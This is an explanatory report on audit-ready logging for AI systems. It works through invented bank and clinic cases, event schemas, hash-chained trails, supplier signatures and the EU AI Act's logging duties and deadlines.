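# Audit-Ready Logging and the Oversight of AI Agents, from Development to Use

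## What makes a record of an AI system ready for an audit?

Audit-ready logging means recording what an AI system does, and what people decide about it, so that someone who was not involved can reconstruct the events later. That person might be a regulator, a court's expert, an external auditor or a member of the company's own compliance staff. From the record alone, they should be able to establish what the system did, which version was running, what settings it used and who approved that setup. Companies that run AI systems already keep many records, but mostly for the engineers who build and repair them, so investigators often cannot find the answers they need.

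*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. A retail bank launches BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' mortgage questions, estimates what they can afford and refers them to the right staff. Human loan officers keep the authority to lend. BankGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. The bank's machine-learning team fine-tunes another company's base model by training it further on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. A model risk committee approves the base model and the dataset. Engineers then write prompt templates, the standing instructions that accompany each customer's question, and connect the model to the product catalogue so that it can look up current rates and eligibility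 rules. They release the assistant behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for only some web and mobile users.

Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer followed BankGPT's guidance, but the bank's underwriters then judged the recommended mortgage unsuitable for someone with that income and risk profile. The risk and compliance teams open a review. They need to know which fine-tuned version was serving that customer's channel at the time, which prompt template and output settings were active, and how the feature flag was set. They also need to see the approvals for that deployment and find out whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix, and on whose authority. Ojewale and colleagues write, without giving figures, that in many current deployments these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads.

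### The basic terms

An event is a single entry in a record, such as a call to the model, a change of settings or a committee's approval. A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes automatically. An audit trail is a log that joins the technical events to the human decisions that authorised them. It is also tamper-evident, which means a reviewer can detect later changes, though nothing prevents them.

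The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in its security glossary. It defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail*, in the fullest definition, must be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation, from start to result. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, uses the two terms interchangeably but adds that the trail must be independently verifiable. These definitions come from computer security, where the usual question is who logged in and what they did. They do not require the approvals that the bank's reviewers are looking for, which are the main thing Ojewale and colleagues add.

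Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a dataset, a model or an output. For BankGPT, it would include where the transcripts came from, who filtered them, and which release of the base model the team started from.

Two roles recur in the law and in most disputes about logs. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market under its name, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work. In Ojewale and colleagues' second invented case, the provider is a vendor that builds NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries for doctors, and the deployer is a health system that puts it into its clinics. The bank is harder to classify because it uses BankGPT in its own business but also built the assistant on someone else's model and offers it to customers under its own label. In its non-binding guide to record-keeping under the EU's AI Act, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025),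 tells both providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control, but neither is likely to hold the whole history.

BankGPT, as described, only answers questions and routes people. If it could order a credit check and file the application, it would be an agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools (other programs it can call). An agent's record has to cover its actions as well as its answers.

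All of these records relate to stages of a system's life: data collection, training, adaptation to a purpose, evaluation, release, operation and retirement. In the bank's case, the first two stages happened mostly at another company. Adaptation covers both the fine-tuning and the prompt templates, since either can change what a customer reads. Ojewale and colleagues' framework stops at monitoring and incident response, but retirement belongs in the list because a complaint can arrive after the bank has replaced the version that caused it. The bank therefore has to keep the log after it retires the system. AESIA advises that destroying a record should always require authorisation and be documented, and that nobody should delete records involved in a legal process without clearance.

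### Three records that are not audit trails

Engineers keep debugging logs to find faults, so these logs hold error messages, response times and perhaps the raw text of failed requests. In the bank's case, the assistant presumably returned a fluent answer in the usual time without triggering an error, so an engineer filtering for errors would miss it. Engineers also tend to discard these logs once a fault is old, and the complaint took months to surface.

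An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, comes closer. This software stores the settings, dataset, code version and scores of each training run so that a team can compare runs and repeat them. The bank could use it to learn how a given model was made. It would be less useful for learning which model and template were used with a customer in March, or who approved that combination, because these tools are built for developers and usually don't record governance decisions.

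*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveys the documentation of 47 delivery platforms, including both of those trackers. Azarang checked whether each platform's default record identifies by content everything that shapes a system's behaviour (the model version, instructions, tools and settings together), using a digital fingerprint that changes whenever any of these change. None of the 47 platforms did this by default. Of the 27 that serve models or agents, 16 gave the combination a version number or name, which is weaker because a name can stay the same while the thing behind it changes. Azarang notes that on one platform, a team-wide routing rule can switch the model that answers while the deployment keeps its identity. The survey grades what vendors document, so a careful bank could well have built a more complete record itself.

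Azarang's motivating case is a software pipeline in actual use whose records could not prove which system had passed its tests. The pipeline had an evaluation suite and a gate that blocked releases until the evaluation passed. The tests had run, but the pipeline approved a release on fourteen evidence records in which the field for the tested system's identity was empty. The only remaining identifier was the name of a server slot, which had stayed the same across two different releases.

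Model cards are documents that developers publish at release, with headings such as intended use, evaluation data, and ethical considerations. An investigator will want them, along with datasheets for datasets and system cards, but all of these are snapshots, usually put together by hand from internal notes. BankGPT's card might list mortgage support as its intended use and give its test scores, but it cannot show what was live on the day of the complaint, because it would be equally true on any other day. Brandes (2026) notes in *Record Sufficiency* that a decision record can cite a model card as evidence, but a model card is not a record of any particular decision.

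Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that records of a system in use must capture what actually happens, because workflows and specifications tend to diverge from daily practice.

### Five properties, and the inquiry without them

Ojewale and colleagues say an audit trail should cover every stage of the lifecycle, keep events in time order, resist silent alteration, be open to auditors, and record decisions as events in their own right. In their replay of the bank's inquiry with such a trail, investigators query one store for everything that happened to the mortgage assistant around the date of the complaint. The results include the fine-tuning run and its data, the evaluation at sign-off, the dates on which each group of users got access, the template in use, and the names of those who gave each approval. The inquiry would fail if any one of the five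 properties were missing, at a different point in each case.

An audit-ready record covers every stage of a system's lifecycle. Suppose the bank's trail starts on the day of deployment. Reviewers can identify the version and the template, and they may well blame the template because it is the only thing they can inspect. The fault might lie in the old transcripts, where bank staff may have recommended the same product to the wrong people. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records that show a problem can suggest that it lies in the wrong place. The record should also cover handoffs between companies, since an outside company made the base model and may patch or retrain it. No single organisation sees the whole lifecycle, so Ojewale and colleagues want trails that can still be linked when each party shares only part of what it holds.

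An audit-ready record shows the order of events. If the bank holds an approval and a record of the change it covers but cannot place them in sequence with the conversation, it cannot tell an authorised change from a hotfix that someone approved afterwards. Azarang found no platform or framework that compares the time of an approval with the time of the evidence it rests on, even though many store both timestamps.

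**Immutability.** Ojewale and colleagues ask that entries be tamper-evident or read-only, which is a weaker requirement than strict immutability. One common technique is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. Without some such protection, the team that wrote the template could edit its history after the complaint came in. The bank's own managers might accept their colleagues' word about what the template used to say, but a regulator has no particular reason to. Records can also be overwritten without anyone acting in bad faith. One system in Azarang's survey replaces its "last modified by" field at every edit, so a reviewer who looks there for the person who authorised a model finds whoever edited the entry most recently.

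**Access for auditors.** A compliance officer who has to ask the engineers to find and interpret each file depends on the people under review, and the work will take weeks. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want structured records that an auditor can search directly, with defined permissions. Cobbe and colleagues warn that keeping everything can cause inadvertent opacity, where reviewers have too much material to use, and that indiscriminate records about people create privacy risks. They propose that records be accurate, proportionate, relevant to the people who will ask for an account, and comprehensible to them. The records that meet these criteria differ by case. In the NoteAssist scenario, patient-safety staff who see a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly an edit. Bank staff reviewing a single complaint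 don't need that kind of statistic.

**Decisions as events.** Approvals, attestations and waivers belong in the same record as the technical changes, with their reasons and limits. An attestation is a signed statement, for instance that a dataset's licence permits its use, and a waiver is a recorded, limited permission to depart from a normal control. Without these entries, the bank could have a perfect technical history showing that the assistant went from a pilot group to all mobile users on a certain date, but not who allowed it. In Azarang's survey, 14 of the 27 model and agent platforms had no approval record, and several stored who requested a deployment but not who approved it.

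The limits of a decision matter as much as the name attached to it. Brandes argues that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome but lose the step between them, and that readers then read too much into the outcome, taking "released" to mean "cleared for any use". BankGPT's committee approved a base model and a dataset. Reviewers must find out whether it also meant to let the assistant recommend particular products to particular customers, and a bare "approved" does not tell them. Software can enforce only part of this. Brandes tested an automatic format check on deliberately damaged sample records. It caught every missing field, but it also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were present but blank.

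Even with all five properties, an audit trail does not show the bank why BankGPT gave bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues say that a trail establishes the order of events, not their cause. If a template changed on Monday and a bad recommendation followed on Tuesday, the bank would have a lead, but it would still have to test the old template against the new one and talk to its staff. The trail would save the bank the time and argument of establishing the basic facts.

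### Where the idea comes from

Archivists and records managers worked out much of this before machine learning was in wide use. ISO's *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016), the second edition of a standard first published in 2001, treats records as evidence of business activity and says organisations should protect the records' authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. Under its definition, evidence must come from the normal course of business and be "inviolate and complete". AESIA's guide for AI systems borrows heavily from the standard, even in its glossary.

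*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recounts how corporate auditors in the 1950s handled the first automated accounting systems by auditing "around the computer", using manual procedures that did not examine the machine. In the 1970s, the Equity Funding Corporation fraud scandal and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting software, and auditors then had to examine the software itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required still more attention to financial reporting and fraud detection. Other industries also keep records that can be checked. US law requires medical device makers to keep a design history file, with evidence that they followed the required steps at every stage of development, and commercial aircraft carry flight data recorders.

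AI researchers took up these precedents around 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites the flight recorder, calls audit trails "not yet a mature mechanism" for AI, and urges standards bodies to write requirements for them in safety-critical uses. Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit that would leave a "transparency trail" of documents at each step of development, up to the launch decision. In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) argued that a traceable system needs records of how and why people built it, as well as how it worked. Cobbe and colleagues started from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right. They therefore wanted records to cover the whole period from when an organisation commissions a system to any later investigation of it.

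Raji and colleagues and Brandes differ on the value of records written after the fact. Raji and colleagues found that documentation is at times spread over several teams or missing altogether, and they let auditors write it retroactively or have the product team do so. This is sensible for an internal audit before launch, which aims to understand the product and fix it. Brandes, drawing on US courts' suspicion of reasons that an agency gives only after the fact, argues that a record written later may be accurate but that a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. If BankGPT's product team now writes a memo explaining why it widened the rollout, the memo may help the bank's own reviewers, but the customer's lawyer can fairly ask why nobody wrote it at the time.

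## What should be recorded while a model is built, tested and approved?

An organisation has to know beforehand which moments call for an entry if people are to write down their reasons at the time. Ojewale and colleagues list what to record at each stage of a model's life, from the first training data to daily operation. Each item answers a question that someone is likely to ask, sometimes years later.

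### Training data and the choice of a base model

The developer first records the source of each part of the training data, how it was collected, and any licence or restriction. The developer then records how the team filtered the data and removed duplicates, and gives the finished dataset a version identifier. The records also have to show which dataset version each training run used. A publisher might later ask whether the model learned from its articles, and a list of sources would not settle that, because filtering may have removed the articles before training.

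In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what should go in a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is an inventory of a product's components. The list has ten entries for a dataset, including its licence, its sensitivity and a hash (a digital fingerprint of the file). The provenance entry covers collection, cleaning and labelling, and the method used to produce any synthetic data. The list will probably change as AI does, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency ANSSI. An organisation starting from nothing could copy these fields into its dataset entries. However, the fields don't record decisions, so the inventory cannot show who agreed to use a dataset with an unclear licence. Ojewale and colleagues would log that exception as a waiver, and would also log the approval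 to start a large training run.

For training, the developer records the model's family and version and enough of the configuration to repeat the run. It also keeps the test results that justified releasing the model, with the versions of the benchmarks and scripts. If two releases behave differently, engineers can compare the entries to see what changed. Ojewale and colleagues point to OLMo, an open model whose developers described its data mixture, filters and settings in detail. They want that kind of account in machine-readable form, so that companies building on a model can cite particular entries.

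The mortgage bank did not train a model from scratch, so its audit trail begins when it chooses one. It should record the exact release, whether it uses the model through an API (a connection to the provider's servers) or as downloaded files, the licence terms, and the provider's documents that it relied on. It should also record the intended and excluded uses, and who will own the system in production. Reviewers can then tell which limitations the bank inherited and whether it knew about them. The release identifier matters most for a model behind an API, because the provider may change the model while the bank's settings stay the same. If the bank cannot get the identifier, the G7 list tells authors to enter "unknown", which is better than a blank because a blank could also mean that nobody looked.

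### Fine-tuning, testing and the release decision

A fine-tuning entry links the run to one dataset version and the approval to use it. Human feedback needs its own entries. People may write example answers, rank pairs of answers or try to provoke bad ones. Developers often use the rankings to train a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to show where the feedback came from, which reward models it produced, and which later runs used them.

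OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a case in which that last link mattered. The company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI traced to a reward signal that favoured such mentions. It removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tested the model noticed the same habit. A log would not have revealed the cause, but once OpenAI knew it, the company could have used a log to identify which finished and unfinished models had trained on that signal.

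Ojewale and colleagues would also give a version number to each prompt template, document index, tool and safety filter, and record who changed it and when.

Evaluation entries should record what the tests covered as well as the scores. Suppose the bank's team checked that BankGPT quoted interest rates correctly but never checked whether it recommended suitable mortgages. Reviewers would then learn very little from a high score. If the entry lists the test set and the gaps known at the time, reviewers can tell whether the committee accepted that gap or never heard of it, two failures the bank would fix in different ways.

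The release decision should be recorded next, along with who authorised it, the intended use, and any conditions or waivers. Reviewers need this record to judge whether the system later stayed within what that person approved.

### Deployment settings

A deployment entry links the approved version to a specific running copy. It records the time, the place, the application that called the model, and the settings that shape its answers: the template, output settings, data sources, tools and guardrails (filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs). It also records who may change or withdraw the system and which users can access it. Ojewale and colleagues ask for enough detail to tell when a configuration change could plausibly explain a change in results, but not for every low-level setting.

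Anthropic had to reconstruct such a history in the spring of 2026, after users complained that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. It traced the complaints to three separate changes. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which the company added to the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions) on April 16 and withdrew on April 20. Each change affected a different portion of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic evidently had records, since it could date its changes to the day, but the search still took weeks. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem.

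After release, the audit trail should also include complaints, incidents and the response to each. When the bank releases a corrected version, the record of the new deployment should link to the reason for the change, a new evaluation and a new approval.

### Approvals, waivers and attestations

Software can write most of these entries automatically, but people have to write the rest. Ojewale and colleagues define three types of human-written entry, all with the same basic fields: the person responsible, a reason or statement, identifiers for what the entry applies to, any limits, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. In practice, each type depends on a different field.

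| Event | What the person records | The field that matters most | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Consent to a step, such as using a dataset, deploying a version or widening a rollout | Limits: which users, which places, until when | The head of model risk allows a pilot with 5% of users |
| Waiver | Permission to depart from a normal control | The end date or boundary of the exception | A director lets one urgent template fix go live before the full tests, for seven days |
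| Attestation | A statement that something is true | The exact statement, and the evidence for it | A lawyer confirms that the bank may use the transcripts for training |

A record containing only the word "approved" gives reviewers little information, yet Ojewale and colleagues' software makes it optional to record the limits of what was approved. An organisation can make this field compulsory in a configuration file, and should do so for approvals. A waiver without an end date is also a problem, because after a few months nobody can distinguish it from a change of policy.

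### The schema and the three layers

Every event, from a person or a machine, has the same twelve core fields. Here they are with example values for the bank's pilot approval.

| Field | What it holds | Value for the pilot approval |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | A unique identifier for the entry | evt-0006 |
| timestamp | Date and time in a standard internet format | 2026-02-11T11:00:00Z |
| system | The software that produced the entry | governance-tool |
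| actor | The person or program responsible | head of model risk |
| event_type | The kind of event | Approval |
| model_id | The model concerned | bankgpt-v3 |
| dataset_id | The dataset concerned, if any | transcripts-v4 |
| deployment_id | The running copy concerned, if any | mortgage-chat |
| details | Everything specific to this kind of event | Reason, limits, link to the risk assessment |
| prev_hash | The fingerprint of the previous entry | 9c1f… |
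| curr_hash | The fingerprint of this entry | 47ab… |
| sig | An optional digital signature | Signature of the bank's risk department |

The three identifiers for model, dataset and deployment link the events in the trail, so a reviewer who filters on "mortgage-chat" gets everything that happened to that assistant in order. But a careless team could give two different sets of weights the name bankgpt-v3, as happened with the server slot in Azarang's pipeline. Ojewale and colleagues include a checksum, a fingerprint of the model's files, in the details field of training events, and reviewers should compare it rather than trust the name.

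The schema gives the least help with the details field, which can hold anything. An approver might write there that the pilot should "start small", which a program cannot compare with a percentage. Ojewale and colleagues expect each sector to add a profile, a set of extra required fields and rules on top of the core. The bank's profile would have to require the permitted share of users to be a number.

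The architecture around the schema has three layers. In the *capture* layer, small pieces of code called emitters send an entry whenever something happens in the training software, the release pipeline or the live service. People record their decisions in the same stream with a form or command. To protect privacy, an emitter in the live service can send a fingerprint or a redacted summary of a conversation and leave the full text in a more restricted store.

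The *store* layer keeps the entries in a sequence that software can add to but nobody can edit unnoticed. A bank could use a database with write-once settings, or keep plain files and deposit their fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. Where several companies contribute, a neutral party could run the ledger. In the *use* layer, auditors check that the chain of fingerprints is intact, rebuild the timeline of one deployment, compare two releases, and export selected events as evidence. The system can also log each export to record who looked at what.

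### Ten events for the mortgage assistant

The log below covers BankGPT from its data to the complaint. Its event types come from Ojewale and colleagues, but the dates, names and numbers are invented.

| No. | Time (2026) | Actor | Event type | Main details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Feb, 10:05 | Data engineer | DatasetRegistered | transcripts-v4, with source, row count and hash |
| 2 | 3 Feb, 14:30 | Model risk committee | Approval | Base model and transcripts-v4, for mortgage support |
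| 3 | 4 Feb, 09:00 | Training job | FineTuneStart | bankgpt-v3 on transcripts-v4, code version, settings |
| 4 | 4 Feb, 21:40 | Training job | FineTuneEnd | Checksum of the finished weights |
| 5 | 9 Feb, 16:15 | Test job | Evaluation | 600 questions on rates and rules; none on suitability |
| 6 | 11 Feb, 11:00 | Head of model risk | Approval | bankgpt-v3 on mortgage-chat, at most 5% of users, until 31 March |
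| 7 | 12 Feb, 08:00 | Release pipeline | DeploymentCompleted | mortgage-chat live for 5% of users |
| 8 | 20 Feb, 13:20 | Prompt engineer | ServingConfigChanged | Template 7 replaced by template 8 |
| 9 | 2 Mar, 17:45 | Release engineer | RolloutChanged | Share of users raised from 5% to 100% |
| 10 | 18 May, 09:30 | Risk team | IncidentOpened | Complaint about a conversation on 14 April |

A person can spot the gap between events 6 and 9 in a ten-row table, but in a real log, with thousands of entries between them, reviewers need a query. This query finds every deployment or rollout change that lacks an earlier, unexpired approval or waiver for a large enough share of users. It assumes that the bank has extracted the share, the permitted maximum and the expiry date from the details field.

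```
SELECT r.event_id, r.timestamp, r.actor, r.share
FROM events r
WHERE r.event_type IN ('DeploymentCompleted', 'RolloutChanged')
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM events a
    WHERE a.event_type IN ('Approval', 'RiskWaiver')
      AND a.model_id = r.model_id
      AND a.deployment_id = r.deployment_id
      AND a.timestamp < r.timestamp
      AND a.expires > r.timestamp
      AND a.max_share >= r.share
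  );
```

The query skips event 7, which event 6 covers, and returns event 9. The reviewers now know that a release engineer opened the assistant to everyone on 2 March and that no approval or waiver in the log allowed it. The engineer may have had verbal approval from someone senior, so the reviewers' next step is to ask the engineer.

The query has three gaps. It does not return event 8, because it covers only deployments and rollout changes. If the bank wants to require approval for template changes, the query has to cover ServingConfigChanged events too, and approvals have to name the template. The query would also miss a pilot that overran. If nobody had changed the rollout, the assistant would have kept serving 5% of users after 31 March without permission, and the log would contain no event to flag, because nothing is logged when an expiry date passes. Finally, event 9 is in the log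 only because the tool that controls the feature flag has an emitter. If the engineer had used a console that was not connected to the trail, the query would have returned nothing.

The bank would have preferred to prevent the change rather than discover it in May. As an example for high-risk uses, Ojewale and colleagues suggest a profile rule that requires an in-scope approval before any DeploymentCompleted event. This log satisfies that rule because event 6 comes before event 7, but the unauthorised step was a RolloutChanged event, which the rule does not cover. To prevent it, the rule would have to block any deployment or rollout change unless an unexpired approval or waiver names the same model and deployment and permits at least the new share of users.

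Even the better rule can't block an action if software only checks it against the log afterwards. As Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Guarded Commits*, "Logs describe past events; they do not authorize the next action." In their design, each approval is a structured record that identifies the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the policy in force and the exact item approved. A small program called a commit adapter checks that record just before the action, and only the adapter holds the credential needed to carry it out. At the bank, the engineer would request 100%, the adapter would find approval for 5%, and the request would go back to a person. This works only if the engineer has no other way to change the flag, which depends on how the bank hands out passwords and has little to do with logging.

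Bindschaedler and colleagues designed this for actions that software cannot undo, such as merging code or publishing a translation. A bank can reverse a rollout but not the advice customers received in the meantime, so extending the design to rollouts seems fair. Their evidence is still thin. They rebuilt the records from 271,035 past decisions and other traces in code review, translation and writing assistance, and tested their plan checker on artificial workflows with deliberate faults, which it rejected. They did not try the design in a working approval process, and they leave out approvals that need several people, as those of a model risk committee usually do.

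### Linking the records of several companies

BankGPT's base model came from a provider that will not open its training logs to every customer. For such cases, Ojewale and colleagues propose a signed reference. The provider keeps its full record and publishes a pointer containing the address of its store, the identifier of the log and the identifier of the event. It adds a few harmless facts, such as the model version, the hashes of its files and a general attestation about the data, and signs everything with a private key. The bank copies the reference into its own entry for the choice of base model. An auditor can then use the provider's public key to check who issued the reference, and check the bank's files against the hashes. If a dispute turns on the training data, a regulator knows which entry to demand from the provider.

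The pointer identifies an entry but doesn't include a hash of its contents, so a provider could in principle rewrite the entry before the regulator sees it. The bank would be wise to ask for the entry's hash as part of the reference. A bank that reaches the model only through an API also has no files to compare.

Companies already use part of this scheme. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which a publisher lists the hash of every file in a release, such as weights, settings or even datasets, and signs the list. If a file is changed, its hash no longer matches the one listed. Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has used this format to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. So far the signature establishes who published the files and that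 they are unaltered. The paper lists training data sources among the details the format's working group hopes to add.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, goes further and covers the steps between the files. It runs data preparation and training inside a protected area of the processor, which the cloud company cannot easily read or alter. After each step, it signs a record that lists the inputs, outputs and software and includes the hash of the previous record. A buyer can follow the chain from the finished model back to the data without seeing the data. In two case studies, which fine-tuned fairly small language models, the system added less than 8% overhead to training. Support for attesting graphics chips was still incomplete, and training across many machines was left for future work, so we can infer little about frontier models from this result.

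None of these signatures covers human approval. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating signed build records as proof of human authority or of a system's safety, unless the signing scheme was designed to establish them. A valid signature on the base model does not show whether the committee should have accepted that model, and evidence of the approval still has to come from the bank's own audit trail.

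### The library, and what nobody has tested

Ojewale and colleagues wrote an open-source Python library, llm-audit-trail, to show that engineers can add such a trail to ordinary tools with little work. A few lines of code attach it to Hugging Face's training software, after which it logs the start and end of a run, each test and each saved checkpoint. Other parts of the library register datasets and record requests to a live model, storing hashes of the question and answer instead of the full text. Risk staff can enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line, which prompts for each field and can suggest recent identifiers. All entries go into one text file and are linked by a hash chain, and a checking function reports the first entry that breaks the chain.

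The library is a proof of concept and covers only part of the design. Its entries have the two hash fields but no signatures, and it leaves access control and encryption to whoever deploys it. Ojewale and colleagues do not report building the signed references or the profile rules, so the bank would have to check BankGPT's rollout itself. They call the overhead modest but give no timings. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports timings for a later library that draws on their work. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, while a single step in an AI workflow typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Both libraries depend on people and programs recording events honestly.

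Neither project tested its library with auditors. Ojewale and colleagues reasoned through how the investigations at the bank and the clinic would go with the trail in place. A real reviewer might find that the schema omits something obvious, or might be overwhelmed by the records, since a busy system can produce millions of entries. Staff might also enter a single word as the reason for an approval just to complete the form. Ojewale and colleagues propose studies of how developers, auditors and regulators use such records, and field experiments on whether people behave differently when they know the trail exists.

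## What does the law require to be logged, by whom and from when?

No law requires the mortgage bank to adopt Ojewale and colleagues' twelve fields. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires automatic logs only for high-risk AI systems, which it regulates strictly because of how they are used, and it lets the provider decide most of what the logs contain. Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep them. None of these duties applies yet in December 2026.

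The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for corporate leaders, describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The system can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, education, employment or credit scoring. It can also be a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

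It is unclear whether BankGPT belongs on the first list. It leaves lending decisions to people, but it estimates what customers can afford, which a regulator might treat as part of judging their creditworthiness. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before release, and the authorities can ask to see it.

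### Article 12, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that a high-risk system "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. This is a design requirement, so it falls on the provider. The system itself has to write the entries, so a spreadsheet that staff fill in after each use would not meet it. The paragraph specifies no events, fields or format.

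Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and lists three things that the recorded events must help people do.

**Spotting risks and major changes.** The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines two legal terms. A system "presents a risk" if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is acceptable for its purpose. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If engineers connected BankGPT to the lending system so that it rejected applications by itself, the log should show that change.

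**Post-market monitoring.** Providers must collect and analyse evidence about their systems after release, and some of it will come from deployers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

**Monitoring by the deployer.** Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to monitor how it operates. If a serious incident occurs, the organisation must inform the provider and stop using the system. Monitoring is hardly possible unless the system provides information to examine.

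Paragraph 2 does not require logs to record approvals, waivers or reasons. In CEN's draft, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to check that the running system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Such logs would show the bank's reviewers which version was live, but not who allowed the release engineer to open the assistant to everyone. The Act's documentation rules come closer to requiring a record of human decisions. AESIA notes that Annex IV requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

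Paragraph 3 sets minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Their logs must include:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
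- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last field is there because Article 14(5) bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. This field is the only place where Article 12 explicitly requires named people in the log. The third field covers only inputs that produced a match, so a reviewer with just the minimum fields could investigate a wrongful match but could not find cases where the system missed someone. This limit also means that the deployer does not have to store the faces of everyone who matched nobody.

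### Who must keep the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other EU or national laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period.

Under a separate rule, financial institutions already subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law keep AI logs as part of the documentation that law requires. The bank would therefore file BankGPT's logs with its other regulated records and presumably keep them for the same periods.

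The Act makes the duty to keep logs depend on who controls them, but it does not define "control". An employer that runs a system on its own servers holds the logs. If the vendor hosts the system, the vendor probably holds them, and the employer may have nothing to keep. The employer still has to monitor the system, so it should secure access to the logs in its contract. By contrast, when a provider builds on another company's model, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to get the exact release identifier of a model behind an API.

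Six months can be too short. If a company promotes staff once a year, an employee who suspects a pattern will need records from at least two rounds, which a six-month log never covers. CEN's draft would require providers to plan for longer retention where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, so that logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

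The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the parts of the Act that contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, but did not change what those articles require. The legislators' explanation was that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the day the amendment took effect, six days before the old deadline. Many web pages still give August 2026 as the date the high-risk rules apply, which is now out of date.

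| Type of system | How the Act covers it | When logging duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Staff promotion, credit scoring, remote biometric identification | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, such as insulin delivery | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section B, through the EU's machinery law | By 2 August 2028, under rules the Commission must still adopt |

Systems already on sale may be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling more units without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A company could buy promotion software that first went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without an Article 12 log. Providers update AI products often, so disputes over which changes are significant seem likely, and a provider will need good records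 of its changes to win one.

Product makers may also get lighter duties. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some requirements for Section A products if the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The requirements it can limit include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to keep the logs it controls even if the manufacturer's duties were reduced.

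### How the standards fill in the text

Article 12 is short, and a provider could reasonably ask what counts as an "event" or how precise a timestamp must be. The EU expects technical standards to answer such questions. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming that they comply with the requirements it covers.

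Two logging standards are forthcoming. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 contains the technical specification, and CEN's draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and ties it to Article 12.

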